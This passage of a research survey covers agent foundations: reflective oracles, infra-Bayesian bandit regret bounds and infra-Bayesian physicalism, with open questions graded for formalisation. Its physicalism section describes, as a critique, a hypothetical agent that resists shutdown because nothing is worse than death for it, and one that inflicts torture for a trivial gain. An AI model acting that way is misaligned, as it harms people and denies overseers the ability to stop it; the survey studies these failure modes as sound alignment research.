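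In all these models the agent's own policy stays outside the environment it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes the policy in that environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a program for a whole universe that outputs the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent also has to predict itself. Its own action then becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates. A simplicity prior encourages such reasoning, because a program that describes two similar agents is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

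Meulemans and colleagues give these agents a grain of truth using either reflective oracles or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a Solomonoff-style mixture ρ over programs that can query an oracle about whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above p. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't redistribute the probability lost when programs fail to halt. However, it requires all agents to share one prior. It also limits each program's oracle calls per output bit, so agents can plan only finitely many steps ahead.

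If the planning depth grows without limit and the planning error tends to zero, these agents converge to approximate best responses to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their actions correlate with those of others. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. With a fixed planning depth, the agents can fail to converge even to these best responses. The counterexample adapts the dogmatic prior and also refutes a 2023 conjecture about Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

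### Open questions

Wyeth and colleagues call a probability measure estimable if a program can compute it to any requested precision. Every estimable measure belongs to the oracle class whichever reflective oracle is used, and they ask whether any other measure also belongs for every oracle. The question is ready as stated (grade 1) because they define all the terms exactly. The answer is probably no. The tree search suggests that reflective oracles correspond to the infinite paths through a computable tree with finitely many branches at each node. By a classical theorem, anything computable from every such path is computable without one.

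Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior has only one reflective universal inductor. For the full class of priors they allow, this question is also grade 1, and the answer seems to be no, because a specially constructed prior seems to have at least two. This prior gives weight 0.9 to a program that queries the oracle on whether the first bit is more likely than not to be 1, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes, ρ gives 1 a probability of at least 0.9. If it answers no, that probability is at most 0.1. Both answers are therefore correct when given, and a fixed-point argument should extend each to a complete oracle. The question for natural priors is grade 2, since it depends on which universal machines count as natural.

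Four more questions need a choice of definition (grade 2):

- When does an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, without deliberate exploration, converge to a best response to its own beliefs? The known proof assumes that an arbitrary action doesn't worsen the agent's expected shortfall much more than an action it predicts for itself. This fails for some Solomonoff priors, so someone must specify a narrower class of environments and priors.
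- Can one oracle combine the advantages of both kinds, with unlimited planning, different priors for different agents, and no arbitrary treatment of programs that don't halt? Someone has to make the last condition exact.
- How close to computable can a reflective oracle be? There are many levels between computable and limit-computable, and more than one scale for comparing them.
- How uncomputable is AIXI? The answer may depend on how it breaks ties, which its definition leaves open.

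Wyeth and colleagues also ask how central and unique reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain of truth problem. This is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because "central" has no definition. A sharper question is whether programs with a reflective oracle can represent every limit-computable solution that includes all estimable measures. That would be grade 2, because "represent" could mean that the classes are equal or only that one contains the other.

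Leike and Hutter end by asking what would be a good optimality criterion for a generally intelligent agent, which is also grade 3. This question matters more for safety than the others. The criteria they examined depend on the choice of prior, hold for every policy, are impossible to meet, or reward exploration that could destroy the agent, so a proof that an agent is "optimal" in one of these senses would give little reason to trust it.

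## Infra-Bayesian learning and its regret bounds

A reflective oracle restores the true environment to an agent's hypotheses, but no program can compute such an oracle. A learner on real hardware is simpler than its world, which contains the learner itself, other agents and far more physics than it can simulate. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to learn. Realizability therefore fails, because the learner's hypotheses don't include the true environment.

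Agnostic learning, one standard response, assumes nothing about the environment and aims to do about as well as the best strategy on a given list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that this usually takes an unmanageable amount of data in reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment but lets each one describe only part of it.

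### Worst-case beliefs

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The residents of one district make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can specify the expected total without specifying how the trips are divided.

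Formally, a hypothesis h assigns each action x a credal set h(x), a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes y. In every round nature may pick any distribution in the set, and it may take the agent's past actions into account. The agent values an action by its worst case:

v_h(x) = min { E_P[r(x, y)] : P in h(x) }

The best guarantee available under h is V_h, the maximum of v_h(x) over all actions x. The realizability assumption is weaker here but still present, because some hypothesis on the list must allow what nature does. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true but guarantees almost nothing.

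*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 has done well for a long time, because nature could lower arm 1's probability as soon as the agent switched.

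Such an agent may abandon its plan when it learns something. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" might win with probability only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on "black or yellow". It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditions each distribution in its credal set, the worst-case probability is now 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it switches to "red or yellow", even though both bets would have won if the ball were yellow.

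The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording, for each distribution, what the agent would have earned in the cases the observation ruled out. If black has probability p, a yellow ball would have contributed 2/3 − p to the expected value of either bet. Adding this back makes "black or yellow" worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which is 1/3 at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan.

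### Regret, learnability and traps

If h is true, the agent's infra-Bayesian regret after N rounds is

N · V_h − E[r₁ + … + r_N]

for the worst behaviour of nature that h allows. The agent competes with the best guarantee, not with the best it could have done in hindsight. In the two-armed example V_h is 0.4. If arm 1 in fact pays 0.7 on average and arm 2 pays 0.4, an agent that pulls arm 2 loses 0.3 per round by the ordinary measure, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero.

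That agent has nothing to learn, because it has only one hypothesis. With a second hypothesis, under which arm 1 yields at least 0.6, the agent can play arm 1 until its average reward falls to 0.6 minus a margin for bad luck, then switch to arm 2 for good. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent almost never switches, and it gets at least 0.6 per round. If only the first is true, then apart from a short early stretch, arm 1 has yielded close to 0.6 on average up to the switch, which is more than 0.4. With a suitable margin, regret grows no faster than log N, even if the agent never finds out which hypothesis is true.

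Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps its regret below a constant times Nᵖ, for some p < 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. In environments with a lasting state, the usual requirement is that average regret per step tends to zero as the horizon grows.

A trap is a mistake that the agent can't undo, like choosing the wrong door in the earlier two-door example, where no policy has low regret in both environments. Credal sets don't help, because an ordinary hypothesis is a credal set with one member. The theorems below avoid traps by covering only tasks that restart after each episode and bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" and no state carries over between choices.

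### Linear bandits with credal sets

In Kosoy's main theorem, a hypothesis is a vector in a space of dimension D. For each arm it imposes W linear equations on the expected outcome, and the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies them. The algorithm, called IUCB, works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, find the one with the highest guarantee V_h.
2. Play that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly and average the outcomes.
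3. Once the average is precise enough to narrow the list substantially, remove the hypotheses that don't fit it, and start again.

The agent is pessimistic about nature but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's guarantee, which is at least the true one's. If they don't fit, the agent learns something, and this can happen only about D² times before the list is too narrow for the remaining errors to matter. The expected regret is at most

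Õ( R · D² · W^(5/6) · √N / S + D² · C )

where Õ hides logarithmic factors and C is the range of the reward. The number of arms doesn't appear, and there may be infinitely many.

R and S have no counterpart in the theory of ordinary linear bandits. R is a generalised condition number, which is large when the equations are much more sensitive to some changes in the outcome than to others. S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equations pick out a line across it. If the line passes 0.6 from the centre, S is at least 0.8. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, the lower bound on S is only 0.14. When the line passes near the edge, a point on it can be just outside the disc yet far from every allowed outcome, so a small estimation error can produce a large error in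 value.

S is 1 if the hypothesis fixes one conditional probability, and at least 1/k if it fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events. Kosoy's thesis, also titled *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), contains examples whose regret rules out any power-law bound that ignores S or R. The thesis also proves that regret grows only logarithmically when there is a positive gap, which roughly means that the best arm outperforms the others by a fixed margin.

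Ordinary linear bandits are the special case with S = 1, R at most 2 and W = 1. The theorem gives a regret bound of Õ(D²√N) for them, although Õ(D√N) is known to be achievable.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy allow any class of hypotheses and ask what makes it learnable. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. At each step a good algorithm should either earn nearly the best reward or gather evidence that separates the remaining hypotheses. The coefficient is the regret the agent can't avoid on hypotheses it can't tell apart given its current belief.

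To define it, take a belief B about what each action leads to and a tolerance ε. The agent picks a probability distribution p over actions, and an opponent picks a weighting μ over the hypotheses, with total weight at most 1. Then

dec(ε, B) = min_p max_μ E[V_h − v_B(a)], subject to E[d(B(a) → h(a))²] ≤ ε²

where a comes from p and h from μ. The distance d(B(a) → h(a)) is the greatest Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) from a distribution in B(a) to the nearest one in h(a). It is zero whenever B(a) lies inside h(a), because no outcome that B predicts could then count against h. Write dec(ε) for the largest value over all beliefs B. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has regret of at most

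2N · dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N)

where β bounds the total squared error of the agent's predictions and α bounds how much they overestimate reward in total, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

The two errors need separate bounds. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm always yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so β doesn't grow, but the agent receives 0.1 less than it predicted in every round.

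For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy control both errors with a prediction market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. The market has one bettor for each hypothesis, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. It also has a pessimist, who profits if the market overestimates reward. They set prices to keep total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. As a result, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses, and α grows like √N. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is at most about 14.5 for any number of rounds.

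In the linear case, this method lowers the regret bound to Õ(D · R · (1/S + 1) · √(WN)). For ordinary linear bandits this becomes Õ(D√N), which closes the gap left by Kosoy's theorem. The proof assumes finite sets of actions and outcomes, but their sizes don't affect the bound.

The method also covers some reinforcement learning problems, such as robust Markov decision processes, which have credal sets in place of transition probabilities. Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode (S and H have new meanings here). Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of Õ(H√(S³AN)) over N episodes, under a condition that roughly limits the total reward in an episode to 1. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues in 2021, grew like N^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

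Appel and Kosoy say their bounds are enough to characterise which classes are learnable. A class isn't learnable if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. It is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and some estimator keeps α and β growing more slowly than N.

The condition on the estimator excludes some classes for which dec(ε) is small. Suppose every point between 0 and 1 is black or white. One action reveals the colour of a random point. Every other action is a guess at the whole colouring, which gives a reward of 1 with probability equal to the share of points it gets right. A guess that matches the agent's belief does well under every colouring close to that belief, so dec(ε) is small. But the sampled points carry no information about the others, so no algorithm can learn the class of all colourings.

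### Predicting sets of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to pure prediction. The learner may predict several labels at once, and the true hypothesis allows several. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. If the true hypothesis allows rain or sun tomorrow, "rain or sun" is always correct, "rain" is a mistake on a sunny day, and "rain, sun or snow" is always a mistake.

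Kosoy proves that for every class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, either constant, proportional to √N, or N itself. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses an easier version of this problem to predict sequences. In that version, the learner names one label and makes a mistake only if the true hypothesis rules out that label.

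### What a computer can run

In comments on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy suggested that nobody had an efficient algorithm for these bandits probably because nobody had yet taken the time to find one. Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper shows that the problem is harder than Kosoy had suggested.

There is an efficient algorithm for one case. The arms and the outcomes must each form a Euclidean ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must impose linear equations on the arm and the expected outcome jointly. S must also stay above a known cutoff. The algorithm then achieves Õ(√N) regret. Its running time is polynomial in N, the size of the problem's description, and the numerical values of 1/S and the reward range, rather than their number of digits.

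The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has learned to predict. It scores each arm by the lowest value, over possible outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty λp, where p measures how far the outcome lies outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the best score until, after n plays, n times the penalty of the average outcome has reached λ. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and starts a new block.

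Up to logarithmic factors, a block of n rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret. The ellipsoid grows so much with each block that there are only about log N blocks, so total regret is about λ log N + N/λ. Choosing λ = √N gives the √N bound. With blocks of fixed length, the same approach gave only N^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak proved that weaker bound mostly by themselves, then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √N.

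Small changes to the assumptions make the problem NP-hard:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear, as above | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear, as above | Yes, by a classical algorithm |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear, as above | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear, as above | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear in arm, outcome and hypothesis | NP-hard |

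In the last three rows, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. The simplex of outcomes matters most in practice because it is the natural description whenever an agent has only finitely many possible observations. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

### Experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. Given a single ordinary belief, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

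In the two-armed interval problem, Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the allowed region. By the ordinary measure, an agent that wrongly chooses arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per round, while the infra-Bayesian agent, which chooses arm 2, can lose at most 0.3. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2.

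Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing $1. The closed box holds $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open one. The agent picked the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tests the decision rule and involves no learning.

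The most informative experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an order the agent doesn't know. In a "risky" world, the better-looking arm occasionally pays −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for the order of the arms but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. The table gives results for agents that always choose the action that looks best, with regret measured against an agent that knows the true world.

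| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. These results are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm almost every time, losing 0.4 per round. Even if the Bayesian agent lost the full 960 in every risky world, its average loss would be little more than 10. Worst-case reasoning protects against a wrong prior about danger but leads to high regret when danger is rare.

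### How much is new

In a 2023 critical review, David Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism gains little over classical learning theory. This still looks right for small problems. With k arms, the classical algorithm Exp3 achieves regret of Õ(√(kN)) without credal sets, because its regret is measured against the best arm in hindsight, which does at least as well as the best guarantee. The N^(2/3) bound for robust decision processes also came from work outside the programme, on two-player games.

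Later results go beyond the classical theory. In the traffic example, there are infinitely many settings, conditions vary unpredictably from day to day, and a small change in the lights may cause a sudden change in behaviour. Neither standard type of bandit theory covers this case, but Kosoy's theorem gives a regret bound of Õ(√N). The regret bound for robust decision processes also improved, from N^(2/3) to √N. Both results guarantee only the worst-case value of a true hypothesis, so they are useful only if the class contains a true hypothesis whose worst-case value is high.

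In the comments on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy describes the work as a check, in a toy model, that infra-Bayesian learning doesn't need impossible amounts of data, and leaves open whether linear models will have a place in the final theory. An agent in the real world also has a lasting state and can fall into traps, and none of these theorems covers either.

### Open questions

Appel and Kosoy's bound settles the gap between D²√N and D√N with respect to the amount of data. It is still open whether IUCB itself, with the best choice of its one parameter, achieves Õ(D√N) on every ordinary linear bandit. This problem is ready as stated (grade 1) because the algorithm has an exact definition.

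Another grade 1 question is whether regret has to depend on W, the number of equations. Kosoy asked this about the factor W^(5/6), which Appel and Kosoy reduced to √W but didn't remove. Precisely, the question is whether some algorithm achieves regret of √N times a polynomial in D, R, 1/S and C, up to logarithms of N and those four quantities.

The extension from bandits to reinforcement learning is partly done. For tasks that restart after each episode, Appel and Kosoy ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of Õ(poly(H, S, A) · √N). This question is also grade 1, except that it doesn't fix how many digits a reward can have. Such an algorithm exists if the agent can see which move nature made, but a real agent usually can't. For tasks that never restart, the extension still needs a choice of definition (grade 2) that settles which traps to exclude and how the agent discounts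 the future.

Four other problems are grade 2:

- How must regret depend on R, S and the size of the gap when there is a positive gap? Ordinary bandits already force logarithmic growth, but with infinitely many arms there are several ways to define the gap, and the thesis asks for lower bounds without specifying their form.
- Can a non-linear measure of dimension replace D? For ordinary bandits, the eluder dimension roughly counts how many arms an agent can try in a row that are each still unpredictable from the earlier ones. With credal sets, "unpredictable" could refer to the whole set or only to its worst case. The bound based on dec(ε) applies to non-linear classes but doesn't supply such a dimension.
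- What condition is both necessary and sufficient for learnability? The colouring example shows that dec(ε) isn't enough by itself, and a condition that merely restated learnability would also qualify, so someone must specify what the answer may refer to. Even when estimation is easy, the known rates are far apart. If dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the best possible regret is somewhere between √N and N^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.
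- Do the bandit bounds extend to beliefs that also record the value of ruled-out cases, as the infra-Bayesian update requires? Someone must first choose which of these beliefs to allow as hypotheses.

Kosoy and Pathak ask whether adding some set of "natural" oracles to one that finds the best arm for a known hypothesis would always make learning efficient. This is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes an oracle that simply returns a good learner's next move, which would work. For alignment, the question about tasks that never restart matters most, because an AI system in the real world can't start again after a catastrophe.

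## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agent in the bandit theorems is outside its environment, so its hypotheses only describe what it will observe. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) ask how an agent that is a program running in the world can hold beliefs about that world, and about which computations run in it, without giving itself a privileged place.

An agent that predicts its own inputs, as AIXI does, needs a "bridge rule" in addition to the laws of physics. The rule locates the agent's camera in the universe and translates particles and fields into pixels, and it may well be longer than the laws. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of the input. The hypothesis "physics is normal until every pixel goes black,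 and then a constant of nature changes" is therefore only slightly more complex than normal physics, and the agent takes it seriously. The same event is very complicated to describe in terms of particles, and no physicist would expect it to change a constant.

Such an agent also can't favour a theory like evolution for explaining the agent's existence, because its hypotheses only cover what it observes. It may also be open to manipulation. If someone in another universe simulated the agent and made its inputs easy to locate, the simulation could have a shorter bridge rule than the truth, and the agent would come to believe it was in the simulation.

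Kosoy and Appel argue that a long bridge rule can be a much bigger problem for learning to act than for pure prediction. In pure prediction, 1,000 extra bits of description add at most about 1,000 bits to the total prediction error. But an agent that has to find an n-bit password by trial and error needs about 2ⁿ attempts, even though the password adds only n bits to a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that the agents they propose learn faster.

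### Beliefs about computations and physics

Given a finite set of programs, each with finitely many possible outputs, a computational universe y assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two yes-or-no programs, Γ has four members, only one of which is correct. The agent can't run every program, so it doesn't know which assignment is correct. The programs include the agent's own code applied to each history it might face.

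A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ of physical states and a belief Θ about pairs (y, x), where x is a state in Φ. The states might be particles in one hypothesis and fields in another. Θ is a variant of a credal set whose members are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that they may sum to less than 1. The set is closed and convex, contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, and includes at least one full distribution. The agent judges its prospects by the highest expected loss over the set.

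To describe which programs a universe runs, Kosoy and Appel add a set α of the computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. If all members of α agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If anyone has calculated this product, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, then 7 × 9 = 63 in every member of α.

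### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a belief Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

- Every triple with positive probability has y in α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following procedure gives a member of Θ: replace y by s(y) in each triple, delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then drop α.

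The idea is that changing the output of a program that the universe doesn't run should make no physical difference.

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The agent has no idea which output is correct. If α = {0, 1}, the program doesn't run. Let q(on) be the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is on, and let q(off) be the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is off.

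1. Let s change every output to 1. All the "not run" triples survive, because 1 is in α. The result must fit the lamp's behaviour for output 1, so q(on) ≤ 0.9 and q(off) ≤ 0.1.
2. Let s change every output to 0. By the same reasoning, q(on) ≤ 0.2 and q(off) ≤ 0.8.
3. Together these give q(on) ≤ 0.2 and q(off) ≤ 0.1, so the probability that the program doesn't run is at most 0.3.
4. If α contains only the actual output, changing the output deletes the triple, so there is no such limit. The program therefore runs with a probability between 0.7 and 1.

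In general, the limit in step 3 is 1 minus the total variation distance between the lamp's two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. If the lamp copies the output exactly, the limit is 0 and the program certainly runs. If the lamp ignores the program, the limit is 1.

The example depends on the agent having no definite probability for the output. If the agent were certain that the output was 1, Θ would contain nothing with output 0. Step 2 would then force q to be 0, and the program would count as running even if its output had no effect on the lamp. In a comment on the 2021 post, Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program counts as running.

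Mixing hypotheses before applying the bridge transform also loses information. Suppose the lamp copies the program's output under one hypothesis and shows the opposite under another. The program runs under both. In an even mixture of the two, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the output, so the mixture does not imply that the program runs. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mixes the results.

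### A loss that depends on computations

Because Φ differs between hypotheses, the agent can't define its goals in terms of physical states. Its loss L(y, α) depends instead on what programs output and which of them run. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. Ogren points out that all physicalist agents have losses of the same form, so it is easy to define when two of them share a goal. This is harder for agents whose goals refer to their own actions and observations.

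To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only the cases in which its code follows the policy, and takes the highest expected loss among them. The code has to match the policy only on histories the agent actually experienced, those for which the universe ran each of its earlier decisions. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

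They also define a loss for a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences. It is the loss of the agent's best-off copy, calculated using the worst possible continuation if that copy's life ends early. As a check, they prove that this loss gives the same result as ordinary infra-Bayesian theory when the agent is separate from its environment and nothing simulates it on histories that don't occur.

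### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp example, the agent can be certain that the program runs but never that it doesn't. The same is true in general. If Br(Θ) contains a contribution, it also contains every version of it in which more programs run. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it follows the monotonicity principle, meaning it acts as if running more computations could never make things worse.

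Suppose a program simulates a person in agony, and the loss is 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case always includes the program running somewhere, so the agent expects a loss of 10 whatever it does and has no reason to avoid running it. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes an agent that would create someone and torture them for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes that endless copies of the torture already exist in places it can't see, such as the inside of quarks, and that one more adds almost nothing. It doesn't assume the same about the ice cream, because that would lower its loss and it plans for the worst case.

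For a selfish agent that can only be in a red room or a green room, no outcome can be worse than being in neither room or better than having copies in both. Nothing can therefore be worse for the agent than death, and an extra copy can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. It also rules out the ordinary human preference for no life at all over some imaginable lives.

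Kosoy's main defence is that a closer look at the world may reveal small features that depend on further computations. An agent that had been certain a program wasn't running would then be wrong. With the original bridge transform, a more detailed or better-informed hypothesis only removes possibilities. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy conjectures that this property is important for learning, but says nobody knows whether it is necessary.

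Kosoy and Appel also suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that someone who seems to prefer death may expect it to be followed by something better than the worst case. They argue that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would do nearly what the user wants, except when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. In the ice cream example, however, the agent causes terrible harm for a small benefit without facing any such choice. Kosoy and Appel themselves mention an AI that serves several users by making a separate world for each, in which Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob.

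### The non-monotonic version

Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle by defining hypotheses directly as beliefs about pairs (y, α). A "computationalist hypothesis" must have y in α. In addition, replacing y with s(y), for any function s, and deleting the pairs where s(y) is outside α must give a result that is still within the hypothesis. If the hypothesis allows a case in which a program doesn't run, it must therefore allow every output of that program consistent with α. For example, an agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer.

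A new "conservative" bridge transform derives such hypotheses from physics. It starts from Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal contributions, roughly those with as few programs running as possible. It then adds whatever the definition of a computationalist hypothesis requires. If the lamp ignores the program and the agent doesn't know the output, the program now definitely doesn't run. An agent can therefore try to prevent harmful computations, including simulations it might run while planning. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies instead of only the best-off one.

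The drawback is that learning can now add possibilities. In Ogren's example, the universe has only one physical state, so nothing in it depends on the program. While the agent doesn't know the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program doesn't run, but once the agent learns the output, the transform implies that it does. Adding detail to the agent's description of the universe can have the same effect. If the description of a room leaves out a lamp that copies the output, the transform implies that the program doesn't run, but adding the lamp makes it imply that the program runs. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel expected a change of this kind to harm learning in some way, but nobody has proved that it does.

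### Open questions

Some of the questions in these posts now have answers. Ogren's version shows that a physicalist theory can work without monotonicity. The 2021 post also left open how to handle quantum physics, where the universe has no ordinary probability distribution over states. A note later added to the post says there is a solution, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) develops one, though it calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

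Learnability is the most important open question. Kosoy and Appel expect low regret when an experiment that loses little utility can reveal the true hypothesis. But Ogren lists defining a suitable notion of physicalist regret as remaining work, so their expectation is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3). Kosoy has sketched a candidate in which the agent learns mathematical facts from simulations before it acts, because traps make it impossible in general to learn about the physical world. The sketch does not state all its assumptions about the simulator. There is no regret bound yet, so the argument for physicalism is based on the complexity of hypotheses and not on a proof that these agents do better.

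The question of how to compose hypotheses is partly settled. Ogren proves that intersections and finite mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are again computationalist hypotheses. It is still unclear how to build complicated hypotheses from simple parts. A way to do so would also give a measure of how simple a hypothesis is. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) tried several semantics for a logic meant for this purpose, but none worked. Kosoy's 2023 sketch of a language based on automata has a known error in one of its constructions. This question is also grade 3.

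The other main questions are:

| Question | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does some list of properties single out one bridge transform? | 2 | Someone must choose the list. The trivial rule "every program always runs" already satisfies several natural properties. |
| Can an agent's "physicalist intelligence" be arbitrarily high? | 2 | This measures how rarely a random policy does as well as the agent. It needs an infinite time horizon and a choice of loss, since every agent scores 0 if the loss is constant. |
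| How does the theory extend to infinitely many programs? | 2 | Kosoy has proposed a structure for Γ, but there may be others. |
| Does the match with ordinary infra-Bayesian theory survive when predictors simulate the agent? | 2 | The answer depends on whether the loss counts simulated experiences. |
| What is a natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses? | 3 | "Natural" has no definition. |
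| How should a loss treat goals defined by a random theory of physics? | 3 | The question asks for a definition. |
| Is it an objective fact which programs a universe runs? | 3 | Nobody has defined what two agents would have to agree on. |

None of these questions is ready as stated. The theorems about the two bridge transforms on finite sets are grade 1, but they already have written proofs and only need a machine check.

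### Translating the theory into Lean

The bridge transform should be easy to write in Lean, because it involves only finite sets and convex sets of vectors. Deciding which version of the theory to formalise is harder. Each bandit paper gives its definitions and theorems together, whereas LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists more than 60 posts, including two that contain only proofs for the 2021 post. The 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Appel (under the name Diffractor), now has a warning that its notation is obsolete. It uses the lowest expected utility where the 2021 post uses the highest expected loss. Ogren considers a significant part of the 2021 post obsolete but relies on one of its propositions. Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism".

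Some definitions are also incomplete. The formula for a selfish agent's loss takes a minimum over the histories the agent experiences, but doesn't cover the case where the universe never runs the agent and this set is empty. The surrounding text implies that the loss should then be as high as possible, but Mathlib sets the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0. If all losses are positive, never existing would be the best outcome, and a prover could correctly refute the post's claim that this loss obeys the monotonicity principle.

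## Theorems about power-seeking

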